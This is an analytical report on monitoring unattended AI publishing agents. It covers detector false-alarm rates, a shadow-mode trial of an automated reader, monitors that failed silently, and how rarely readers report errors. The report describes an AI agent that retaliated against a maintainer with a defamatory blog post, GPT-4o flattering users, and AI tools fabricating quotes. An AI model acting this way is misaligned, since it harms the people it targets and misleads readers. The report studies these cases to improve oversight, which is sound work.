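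| Rosset and colleagues' judge, second set of web tasks | 92% | 31% | 3% | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software repair | 32% | 17% | 2% | 61 |
| GPT-5.5, software repair | 82% | 55% | 1.5% | 198 |

These figures are only a guide, because the detectors would perform differently on another task. But when bad runs are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. If the hypothetical detector caught every bad artifact, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 14% to 17%. For half its alerts to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of good artifacts.

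An operator with one daily digest could tolerate the hypothetical detector's errors. It would raise about 21 alerts a year, of which three would be right, and checking 21 editions is much less work than checking 365. It would miss about three bad editions in four years. With 30 such jobs, the same operator would get nearly two alerts a day, six out of seven of them false, and would probably start to ignore them. Advani likewise recommends the word classifier only for choosing which runs a person should review.

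The calculation treats each edition separately, but a fault in a scheduled job often lasts until someone fixes it. The operator could therefore set the alarm to go off only after two flagged editions in a row. If the false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 18 a year to about one. It would also delay the alarm by at least a day and miss a false item that appeared in only one edition.

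### Judging with and without the right answer

Advani could count false successes because every task had a required end state. Some question-answering tests similarly come with correct answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge receives the question, a correct answer and the answer to be assessed, and only has to compare the two answers.

Even a check against a known end state can be wrong. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed a benchmark of computer tasks and agreed that its test scripts had wrongly marked 34 runs as failures. In one of these runs, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of accepted names.

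A published digest has no such reference for its text, but the operator may still have the pages the agent used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much such sources help a judge. On a collection of claims that people had already checked, three judges without the source achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, and guessing gives 0.5. With the source, the same judges reached 0.775 to 0.795, a gain far larger than the differences between judges.

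In one example, an assistant was given three passages about building costs and answered that they didn't include the price of adding a second floor. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them contained a price range.

The judge assessed news summaries no better with only a correct summary for comparison than with nothing. Giving it the correct summary along with the article removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article alone. Two good summaries can include different facts, so the judge may have treated harmless differences as errors. If so, judging the council digest against the local paper's own round-up would cause similar false alarms.

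A judge can also write its own answer first and use that as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this improves the judge's verdicts when its answer is right but makes them worse when that answer is wrong. The method won't help a judge check claims about an event it has no information about, such as last night's council meeting.

A judge that can read the sources still raises many false alarms. Suppose it catches 78% of false items and passes 78% of true ones, roughly in line with Kumar and colleagues' results. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one item in 77% of digests with six true items. It also can't use the sources to detect what the agent never retrieved.

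### What a new publishing job would need

Advani's word classifier relies on how customer-service agents describe refunds and reservations. A digest normally doesn't claim that a task is complete, so an operator would have to find out whether bad editions are worded differently from good ones. A digest may describe an invented vote in exactly the same words as a real one. The trace is probably more useful to check, since it can show that the agent fetched fewer pages than usual.

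The classifier would also need examples from the new job. When Advani moved it between airline and retail, adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class raised the logistic regression's AUROC from about 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83. The boosted trees' AUROC fell to nearly 0.5. If 1% of daily editions are bad, it would take about 14 years to collect 50 bad ones. An operator could produce them sooner by breaking the agent's tools on purpose, but the classifier might then recognise only those faults.

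Someone also has to label the examples by comparing each edition with its sources. Rules can speed this up, but the operator should check them against human judgement first. Advani's phrase lists agreed well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), a rule meant to detect whether an agent had double-checked a faulty calculator scored only 0.29. The rule looked for a repeated calculation or a phrase such as "double-check", so it missed agents that simply used the right number instead of the calculator's.

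The operator should test the classifier on editions published after those it was trained on, because a random split would put the same news stories in both the training and test sets. The operator should also repeat the test whenever the job switches to another model. When Advani trained a classifier on runs by models from 2024 and tested it on runs by newer models, its AUROC was at most 0.73. Running the operator's classifier in shadow mode for the first few months would show how many false alarms it raises before anyone has to respond to them.

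## A pre-registered trial of an automated reader

Wu's follow-up study of October 2026, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a new detector in shadow mode before letting it raise alerts. The detector automates part of user-view observation on the same OpenClaw assistant. Every morning at 06:30, it reads text the system has produced for its user and looks for fail-plausible output. It caught all six old fabrications in Wu's test set but missed four new kinds, and it raised no alerts during the live period Wu set aside for evaluation.

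### Five signals and a judge

The automated reader has two layers. The first searches the text using five fixed rules, which Wu calls signals, and doesn't use a model. Wu derived the rules from postmortems of earlier incidents. In the table, the error message comes from the platform-crisis incident and the other examples are invented.

| Signal | Text that would trigger it |
|---|---|
| Error text where content should be | `HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON` |
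| A phrase from a past fabrication | "The community has released version 37.9" |
| A forced equivalence between unrelated things | "A database lock is essentially a trade embargo" |
| Wording too strong for the source | "Established industry practice", when the only source is a social-media post |
| Repeated boilerplate | "This has far-reaching implications for the field", under five different headings |

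If a signal fires, an LLM judge examines the text and confirms or rejects the suspicion. The judge has to quote its evidence, and the program discards the verdict unless the quotation appears word for word in the artifact. This stops the judge from inventing a passage to object to, although it can still misread a real one.

The judge runs only when a signal fires, so it makes no model calls on days without one. Wu suggests that a judge that compares the text with its sources might catch new kinds of fabrication, and access to sources did greatly improve the judges Kumar and colleagues tested. In this design, though, a fabricated item that matches none of the five rules would never reach the judge. An operator who publishes only one short digest a day could send every edition to a judge, but would get more false alarms.

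The study gives no accuracy figure for the judge. The offline test covered only the signals, and on the 12 live days the program never called the judge.

### What people noticed when there was nothing to read

Wu labelled 3 of the 24 incidents as detectable by a program that reads content, 5 as partly detectable and 16 as undetectable. Testing the program only on incidents it could detect would have made it look much better than it is, and the labels make such selection obvious.

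The labels also appear to conflict with Wu's estimate that a person looking at the output found about 70% of the silent failures. That estimate implies roughly 15 discoveries. Judging the text would explain at most 8 of them, or only 3 if it accounts for just the incidents labelled yes.

People also notice when a message doesn't come, comes late or looks odd. The paper prints only totals for the labels, but Wu's descriptions of the incidents allow a rough check:

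| What the user could notice | Incidents described |
|---|---|
| Nothing arrived | A daily analysis that never ran; 13 hours of blank replies; a nine-hour gateway outage; an evening digest that failed two days running |
| Odd form | Separator strings in message titles; three message windows instead of four |
| Late arrival | None that was only late |

These six incidents would explain most of the gap if it is 7, and half of it if it is 12. They may explain less, because a program that reads content could have spotted the separator strings, and Wu may therefore have labelled that incident "partly". It is also unclear whether a user discovered all six. The best-documented case is the daily analysis. Wu (2026) writes in a blog post, *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine*, that the job missed two runs at 22:30 and that the user noticed 48 hours later. The failed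 evening digest sent an alert, though a useless one, so the user didn't have to notice the missing digest unaided.

Absence and odd form therefore explain much of the conflict, but lateness apparently explains very little. The rest may come from incidents that Wu doesn't describe in enough detail, or from the 70% figure being imprecise.

Simple checks could have replaced the person in several of these cases. A missed-run alert would have caught the missed daily analysis on the first evening, and a count of message windows would have caught the missing fourth window.

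### The offline test

Wu tested the five signals on 14 texts:

| Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Six artifacts from known fail-plausible incidents | 6 of 6 |
| Four legitimate analyses | 0 of 4 |
| Four fabrications of kinds for which no rule existed | 0 of 4 |

The new kinds were a made-up conference acceptance, a made-up co-authorship, a strong claim attributed to a reputable source that didn't support it, and error text that a model had paraphrased. The signals are narrow. For example, a rule that matches `HTTP Error 400` will miss a paraphrase such as "the platform has begun rejecting malformed requests", although both come from the same fault. A sentence announcing a made-up conference acceptance can also be identical to one announcing a real one.

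Wu wrote the signals after studying the incidents that produced those six texts, so the score of 6 of 6 doesn't test whether the signals generalise. A rule that contains a phrase from an old fabrication will match that fabrication. The scoring rules also guarantee a score of 100% on known cases, however many kinds of fabrication the signals miss. A script runs the test whenever someone changes the code and rejects the change if that score falls. If somebody contributes a fabrication that the signals can't catch, it goes into the group of new kinds instead.

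For the same reason, the 0 of 4 doesn't measure how often the program would miss new fabrications in use. Wu chose cases that no rule covered, and future misses must be added to them. The four cases still show that the signals can miss some of the most damaging things a news digest could publish.

### Switching off one signal at a time

Wu also ran sabotage validation on the six known cases. For each case, a script switches off the one signal that should catch it and repeats the test. The validation succeeds if the text then passes as clean, which happened in all six cases.

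This rules out some ways of getting 6 of 6 without a working detector. A program that flagged everything would still flag the text with the signal off. So would a program that caught the text through another rule, in which case the named signal might have no effect. Wu had good reason to worry about this after finding 67 governance checks that had run empty code and passed for months.

Sabotage validation doesn't widen the range of errors a signal can catch, however. A rule that matches one exact phrase will pass if switching it off lets that phrase through, even if no model ever writes the phrase again. The validation also uses prepared text under conditions the developer sets, so it can't show that the live job reads the right files or that its alerts reach anyone. The automated reader later had faults in both areas.

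### The rules for going live

On 29 June, the day Wu connected the program, it raised a false alarm. About ten of its sources use a star-rating field, and the signal for repeated boilerplate counted the repeated ratings as filler. In live mode this would have happened every day. Wu fixed it the same day by requiring the repeated text to contain enough descriptive characters, so repeated sentences still trigger the signal but rows of stars don't. The official shadow period ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July, and the program flagged nothing.

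In live mode, a verdict would count as an anomaly, lower the day's quality score and alert a person. Before looking at the shadow data, Wu fixed three conditions for going live:

- No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
- The program has caught at least one real fault, or the shadow period was clean.
- A clean day costs almost no model calls.

The program met all three conditions, but a program that did nothing would have met them too, so meeting them doesn't show whether the program works. Wu defends the second condition by arguing that a detector that never fires adds no noise, that waiting for a real fault could keep it in shadow mode indefinitely, and that one setting reverses the change. That is a reasonable argument for switching the program on.

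Wu then fixed the rules for analysing the live period. They specify which days count and how a person would judge each alert on the day it appeared. The precision figure excludes doubtful cases. A silent failure within the program's scope counts as a miss if a person finds it before the program does. If the program raises no alerts, the paper must report this as a lack of evidence, not as a success.

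The paper is inconsistent about when Wu froze these rules. The abstract and a diagram caption put the freeze before the live period opened. The detailed description of the rules dates it to 31 July, five days after the first live day but before anyone read the data. By then an audit had examined the first live day and found a fault in the live mode. There were no alerts to classify, so the order can't have changed the result. It would matter in a future trial with alerts, because someone who has seen the first week's output could write rules that suit it.

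The rules excluded the first live day, 26 July, because the program had changed partway through it, and overrode the incorrect mode labels on two report files. The last planned day was also lost because the computer was off, leaving 12 of the 14 planned days.

### Twelve days without an alert

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The program raised no alerts in those 12 days, so its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Wu reports it as undefined rather than as 100%.

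It is still possible to calculate how high an alert rate the silence leaves open. If something happens with probability *r* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit of

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Observation | Rate it is still compatible with |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 clean texts flagged | Up to about 53% |
| 0 alerts in 12 live days | Up to about 22% a day |
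| 0 alerts in 68 live days | Up to about 4% a day |

The last row adds the 56 later live days that Wu counted on 5 October but left out of the formal analysis, because the rules require a new end date to be set before anyone reads the data. An alert rate of 22% a day would mean about 80 alerts a year, and 4% would mean about 16. The true limits are looser, because neither the texts nor the days are independent. For example, the star ratings would have set off the alarm every day, while a source without such a field would never trigger that alert. Wu also picked the four clean texts, which may be easier than the average edition.

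Twelve days is too short to learn much about missed faults either. Wu's first record contains four class D incidents, in which the system turned faulty context into false output, over 55 days. At that rate, 12 days would contain 0.9 on average, with about a 42% chance of none, so even a perfect detector could easily have found nothing. Wu adds that the defenses built after those incidents probably made new ones rarer.

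But the system had faults during the 12 days. The two jobs that saved empty notes were still feeding them into the nightly analysis, a fault that Wu places outside the sources that the program scans. The program also had its own fault. If a source ran more than once a day, the program kept only the last section from that day. Wu found this on 28 September, so it affected the whole live period. A quiet day meant only that the signals matched nothing in the text that the program read.

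During the live period, the operators audited the code twice, which produced 14 findings and 15 further candidates. One of the faults could have led the assistant to cite deleted notes. Wu argues that catching such faults early left the automated reader with less to find. That may be true, but the audits also make the reader's contribution harder to measure.

### Faults that a person found first

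After the formal analysis closed on 9 August, the program continued to report nothing, but people found faults in the text of the nightly analysis at least three times.

On 18 August, the operator noticed two wrong credibility labels. The system marks each source with one of five labels, but the analysis had used a sixth that doesn't exist, surrounded by cautious wording, and had promoted a social-media source to the label for industrial practice. The existing signals checked the strength of the wording, not the labels, so they couldn't detect either error. The same day, Wu added a sixth signal, which takes the list of valid labels from the system's source code and flags any label that is invalid or doesn't fit the source it marks. On that edition, it flagged those two errors and nothing else.

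The other two occasions concerned the same problem. Nearly all the citations in the nightly analysis came from a single month, because the job took a fixed-size portion from one end of an archive that grew over time. Wu's first repair moved the portion to the other end, and the citations then came almost entirely from August. The operators at first explained this as the intended behavior. The repair had passed 22 new tests, but they checked only whether the mechanism worked as written, not which months the user would see. One test also used an archive small enough to fit in full, so the code never had to leave anything out.

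A second redesign fixed the problem, and Wu added a check on the text itself. The check raises an anomaly if the citations cover fewer than three months or if more than 80% of the dates fall in one month. An analysis with 17 of 20 dates in August would fail, while one with 15 in August, three in July and two in June would pass.

While fixing this, the operators found that the job also cut off its alphabetical list of sources. According to the footer, the job had analysed 19 sources in depth, but four of them had never reached the model. Wu doesn't know how long this had been happening, so it may have happened during the quiet live period. None of the signals compares the footer with what the job read. The operators now require every published count to have a test that compares it with what happened, which is a form of count reconciliation.

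Wu's pre-registered rule counts a silent failure in scope as a miss if a person finds it first. The credibility labels fall outside the formal window, but they clearly fit the intent of the rule, since Wu calls them textbook fail-plausible errors. The live evidence so far therefore favours the person. Each of these discoveries became an automatic check within a day or so. The program is most useful for checking every edition for faults that people have already found, so the operator doesn't have to look for them each week. Wu claims no more than this and keeps the weekly reading sessions, now aimed at new problems. Wu doesn't measure how much time the automation saves.

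### The automated reader's own failures

The automated reader is part of a larger daily job that also includes an older LLM critique of the previous day's output. In the first study, Wu mentions that this critique found real faults before the trial, including a fabrication, but gives no details. Between the first version of the job and the end of the trial, Wu recorded ten silent failures in the job. The draft paper listed eight, and Wu found the other two by comparing the list with the project's change log.

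In one failure, the job reported a defect that did not exist. It gave the model only the first 2,000 characters of an artifact. This sample ended in the middle of a word, and the model confidently reported that the artifact was truncated. A person opened the artifact and found it complete.

Giving the model the whole text would have prevented this error, and a note at the end of the sample stating that the original continues might have too. A rule requiring a verbatim quotation wouldn't have prevented it. If the artifact contains "the committee approved" and the sample stops at "the comm", the model can quote "the comm" as its evidence, and a search of the full artifact will find those characters.

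The failure of the live mode went further, because for a day the job's reports described a function that had no effect. In live mode, the automated reader's verdicts were supposed to lower the daily quality score. The job built the prompt for scoring first and added the verdicts to the list of anomalies afterwards, roughly as in this invented sketch:

```
prompt = build_scoring_prompt(anomalies)
anomalies += reader_verdicts       # too late to affect the prompt
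score = ask_model(prompt)
```

The reports still labeled the verdicts as integrated and affecting the score, although the scores were identical to those in shadow mode. Moving the second line to the top would repair the sketch. A code audit found the actual fault on the first live day. The scores could not have exposed it, because there were no verdicts that day, so a working version would have produced the same scores. No real verdict has passed through the repaired code path since.

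| Other failure | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The job looked in the wrong folders, read three disabled jobs and logged success each day | 5 days |
| The program that starts the job never loaded the live-mode setting, so switching it on would have changed nothing | Since installation |
| When the judge was 90% confident that a text was fine, the report showed 90% confidence in a fault | Found before it affected data |
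| If the daily report couldn't be saved, the job hid the error and recorded "ok" | Not known |
| A check for repeated links raised two false alarms about a list that worked or had already been repaired | Would have recurred daily |
| The job's list of failure codes was out of date, so a day when no output could be parsed would have counted as free of anomalies | Since the codes changed |

In the two remaining failures, preview runs and the job's own tests wrote into its production records.

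Before switching the setting on, Wu traced how it would reach the program and found that it was dead. Without that check, the program would have stayed in shadow mode and Wu would have analysed the results as live data. An operator can test for both this fault and the inert live mode by putting a known bad text through the complete live job and confirming that the score falls and the alert arrives.

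The check for repeated links raised one correct alarm between its two false ones, when it found an off-by-one error in the list that prevents repeats. A person reading the job's daily report recognised that the other two were false. People and code audits generally found the job's failures, but with the wrong folders, the job's own critique mentioned an out-of-date warning that led a person to the cause.

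The fault that made the program skip sections of its sources is an eleventh failure, which Wu lists separately because it was discovered after the trial.

### Monitors that reported health because they had failed

When the operators searched the system's monitoring code in August and September, they asked what each monitor would output if the thing it was supposed to check had already failed. In several cases the answer was a reassuring message:

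| Monitor | Fault |
|---|---|
| Audit-log check | It returned "ok" even if the whole log was gone |
| Knowledge-base integrity check | The system only ever ran its reset mode, so an emptied knowledge base would have become the new standard and looked intact the next morning |
| Service-target check | It passed two measures that nobody had ever taken, because a placeholder stood in for the result |
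| Scan for leaked passwords | It gave the same "no leaks" message when the scanner couldn't run |
| Weekly model check | For three months it tested the last backup model and reported the result as the main model's |

Wu describes the whole group as monitors whose own failure reassures people. That fits the first four rows, but the other cases had different faults. The weekly model check worked but checked the wrong model. A monitor for software upgrades existed only in the documentation, with no cron entry and no way to send an alert. A tool meant to save logs when a service hung would have run out of time during the hang and lost the logs it had already collected.

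The scan for leaked passwords has a close parallel outside Wu's system. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026) describes a script that scans code for passwords and confidential text before each commit (a saved change to the code). The script got its search patterns from a helper program. When the helper failed, the script received an empty list and let the commit through. It printed a message that a required component was missing, but nobody read it at the time.

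In both scans, "found nothing" and "could not look" led to the same result. A scan needs a separate outcome for the second case, and that outcome has to stop the process. In shell script, this takes two lines:

```
patterns=$(load_patterns) || exit 1    # the helper failed
[ -n "$patterns" ] || exit 1           # the helper returned nothing
```

The same mistake would disable an automated reader. If the council digest's reader couldn't open today's edition and searched an empty text, none of its signals would fire. Before searching, it should confirm that it has an edition with today's date and a plausible length, and it should record how much it read.

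Wu also found two monitors that reported failures that had not happened. On 22 September, a quality check discarded a correctly formatted analysis and sent the user only an alert. The check calculated a "parse rate" by comparing the numbers of rated items and input items, but the output format had changed four months earlier and the ratio no longer measured anything. The next day, one of the system's two message channels was down for eight hours. The delivery program reported total failure whenever either channel failed, so every job recorded its delivery as failed, although the other channel had delivered everything. As a result, the user also got false critical alerts and duplicate messages.

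## What users report and what they miss

The person who found the faults in Wu's system had also built it and knew what every job should deliver. Most subscribers know much less about the agent behind a digest, and nobody has asked them to look for faults. Their reports are still useful because they are about the text people received, which run statuses and delivery receipts don't cover.

### Who reports incidents at Microsoft

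Microsoft has a much larger record of incidents than Wu's. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in the services that Microsoft's customers use to run and adapt models such as GPT-4. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents.

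The researchers included incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved, provided the record named a generative-AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in its title. They collected hundreds of thousands of these and an equal number from other services for comparison. The people who reported incidents included both engineers and customers, and the paper doesn't separate the two, so users reported an unknown part of the 38.3%. The figure also isn't comparable with Wu's rough 70%, which covers only failures that the automated indicators missed.

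False alarms don't explain the gap. In the generative-AI services, 11.0% of the incidents monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those people reported. Without them, people's share would be about 39%. The services' immaturity probably explains more of the gap, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Microsoft has had more than two years since February 2024 to improve the monitors, so people's share may be different now.

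For an operator who publishes text, the most relevant incidents are those in which the service returned a bad answer but no error. Chen and colleagues call this symptom invalid inference. It was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents they classified by hand, and most of those involved poor-quality answers. They write that users often identified and reported these incidents, but give no figure. The other severe incidents involved slow or failing services and failed deployments, which are much easier to measure automatically.

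Engineers also took longer to resolve incidents reported by people than those detected by monitors, and had to pass more of them to another team (14.3% compared with 9.3%). A monitor's ticket typically names the failing service and links to a repair guide, while a customer may only know that the answers have got worse. The incidents that people reported may also have been harder to resolve. The record contains only incidents for which somebody opened a ticket, so it can't show how many bad answers went unreported.

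### Complaints that looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of a fault that their tests missed and reached users. Both faults affected chat assistants, not scheduled agents, but the accounts describe ways user signals can fail that would also apply to a published digest.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some short requests to servers set up for very long inputs. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a fault in a compiler, software that prepares code for a particular chip, and it sometimes made the model leave out the most probable next word when choosing what to write.

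The routing bug began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the problem much worse. The bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. By late August, the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. It began deploying a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began.

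A calculation with invented numbers shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose people complain about one in 10,000 normal answers and ten in 10,000 faulty ones. If 0.8% of answers are faulty, total complaints rise by about 7%, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary weekly variation. If 16% are faulty, complaints rise by 144%. Anthropic doesn't publish its complaint numbers, so the real increase could have been very different.

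The complaints also seemed to contradict each other. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change, which seemed harmless.

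Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. User reports helped more once Anthropic knew what to look for. After it had found the compiler fault in one model, reports about another, Opus 3, fitted the same pattern. On 12 September it reversed the change for Opus 3 and announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the model was affected.

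The operator of the council digest would find each complaint easier to handle, because all 300 residents receive the same text. If two of them object to the same item, the operator can open that edition and compare it with the council's website. But a digest with 300 readers may get only a few complaints a year, too few to show a trend, so the operator has to take each one seriously.

### Ratings that rewarded a fault

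In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' approval contributed to the fault and to the decision to release the update.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

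Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version. The users seemed to like it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that could block a release tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

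OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. OpenAI doesn't say which signals mattered most. User feedback had supported the update during the test and may have helped to expose the problem two days after the release.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate an answer soon after reading it, when flattery is pleasant and bad advice has not yet done any harm. False news items benefit from early ratings in the same way. A resident may well prefer a lively report that the council has saved the library to an accurate one that it has postponed the decision. An operator who picks the prompt with the best ratings, or passes the ratings back to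 the agent, could end up with more invented news.

### An agent that blogged about its own work

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. According to Willison (2026), it replied to the closed proposal with a link to the post, so Shambaugh found out about it directly.

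Shambaugh analysed the account's public activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that it was running without a person operating it, though a person could still have sent it instructions.

About a week after the post, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduced the operator's account in a later instalment, which is also in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to create and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything it did, and to blog frequently about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The published blog was therefore also the operator's main way of monitoring the agent. Because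 the operator didn't review posts before they went out, the public could read any bad post at least as soon as the operator could.

The operator reports supervising the agent little, mostly in replies of five to ten words. When the agent passed on the negative reaction to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after publishing, and the operator hasn't explained why. The failure was no longer silent, since the error signal had reached a person who could act on it, but the operator did very little.

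Nobody has verified the operator's claim that the agent acted alone, and an operator who wanted to avoid blame would have reason to make it. Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent did act alone at 75%. He gives 20% to the possibility that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. In either of those last two cases, this wasn't a failure of unattended publishing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats the operator's description of a "social experiment" but adds no independent evidence about who wrote the post.

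The affair also led Ars Technica, a news site with human staff, to publish an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported the withdrawal. The site admitted the error and the reporter apologised publicly. Shambaugh knew the quotations were false, but most readers had no way to tell. Readers of a digest that invents a quotation face the same problem, and if the person quoted doesn't subscribe, perhaps nobody who sees the item will recognise the error.

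### Eight signals from readers

Readers can give an operator several kinds of signal, often without meaning to. The delays in this table are rough estimates for a daily digest.

| Signal | Errors it can reveal | Likely delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Missing, late, repeated or absurd editions | Hours to days | People also complain about true news they dislike |
| Correction | False facts that a reader happens to know about | Hours to weeks | The reader may be wrong |
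| Reply | Confusing items and missing context | Hours to days | A false item can start a lively discussion |
| Edit | Errors that someone fixes before reusing the text | Whenever someone reuses it | Many edits are matters of taste |
| Rating | Dull, confusing or badly written editions | Minutes to days | Readers may like a false item |
| Click | Missing editions and items that interest nobody | Minutes to hours | An invented scandal can attract more clicks than real news |
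| Unsubscribe | A long decline in quality | Weeks to months | People leave for many reasons, and some just mute the channel |
| Silence | Nothing by itself | None | It can follow a good edition, an unread one or a false one that everybody believed |

Corrections are the most useful signal of false news because they say what is wrong and often give the right fact. "The vote is next Tuesday" takes a minute to check, whereas "your digest has got worse" could mean anything. The operator still has to check corrections before publishing them. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) cites earlier research in which reporters and the people they had written about often disagreed about whether something was an error.

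Edits can be as specific as corrections. An editor who changes "approved" to "discussed", for example, has probably found a factual error. But an operator sees edits only if readers make them in a shared copy, such as a draft newsletter. If the editor changes only a private copy, the original wording stays online.

Clicks are the quickest signal that a digest is missing. If residents normally open 40 links by noon and have opened none today, the digest probably didn't arrive or its links don't work. But a counter that records clicks before the page loads will miss a broken link, because readers still click on it. Operators also can't use clicks to tell a true story from an invented one with the same headline.

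Ratings are weakly related to accuracy even when the raters know about the errors. Porlezza and colleagues asked people who had been sources for newspaper stories to check those stories. The sources found factual errors in 48% of the American stories and 60% of the Swiss ones, but still rated the newspapers' credibility at an average of 5.1 and 5.5 out of 7, respectively.

The number of factual errors in a story correlated with the newspaper's rating at −0.24 in the United States and −0.17 in Switzerland. Squaring these figures shows that the number of errors was associated with about 6% and 3% of the variation in ratings. For ratings of the story itself, the share was about 20% in the United States and 5% in Switzerland. An operator should therefore ask readers to rate a particular edition rather than the digest in general, but even then a good rating is poor evidence of accuracy. Subscribers'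 ratings are probably even less informative, because most subscribers don't know which items are wrong.

### How rarely people report errors

Silence from users would be reassuring if people usually reported the errors they noticed. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, tested this with stories from ten American newspapers. According to Slate, researchers collected 3,600 local stories and asked one person with first-hand knowledge of each to check it. About 69% replied. They found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked.

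Only 130 of those 1,220 people, about 11%, said they had told the newspaper. Some of the rest thought the error was too small to matter. Others thought a correction would do little good or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. They had some reason for pessimism, since the 130 complaints led to four published corrections. The newspapers corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories in all, just under 2%. Maier discusses the results in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*.

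The 11% may not hold for subscribers to a digest. It could be too high because Maier surveyed people who had taken part in the events or witnessed them, and who often had a personal interest in the story, so they had more reason to write in than an ordinary reader. It could be too low because the survey asked people to look for errors, so they must have found some that they hadn't noticed before and couldn't have reported. Many of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title, and more people might report a serious one, such as a vote that never happened.

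Maier also accepted the sources' judgement of what was wrong. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) explains that Maier tried to limit disputes by counting only "hard" errors, such as wrong names and addresses.

Reporting an error is much easier now than it was for newspaper readers in the past, which may greatly affect how many errors people report. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate suggests that the newspaper received more reports because it had begun to invite them by email and a free phone line, not because it was making more errors. That is plausible, but the newspaper may also have become more willing to publish corrections. Either way, an operator who adds a "report an error" link should expect more reports at first, even if the digest is no worse.

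A report also has to reach someone who will deal with it. In 2009, the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests from readers, some dating from 2004, that nobody had acted on. The digest's operator could create a similar backlog by letting residents reply to a Telegram bot when nobody reads the replies.

### The chance that anyone reports an error

Maier's figure covers only the last of three steps, because a subscriber must open the edition and notice the error before reporting it. Suppose a third of subscribers open an edition, 30% of those notice a particular error and 10% of those who notice it report it. Then 1% of all subscribers report it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one report from *n* subscribers is

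1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

With 50 subscribers, this comes to 39%, so the operator would hear nothing about most such errors. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance that each subscriber reports the error | 50 subscribers | 300 subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

If a link for reporting errors raised the reporting rate from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of 50 subscribers reports an error would rise from 39% to 64%. Adding such a link is probably the cheapest improvement available to an operator with a small audience.

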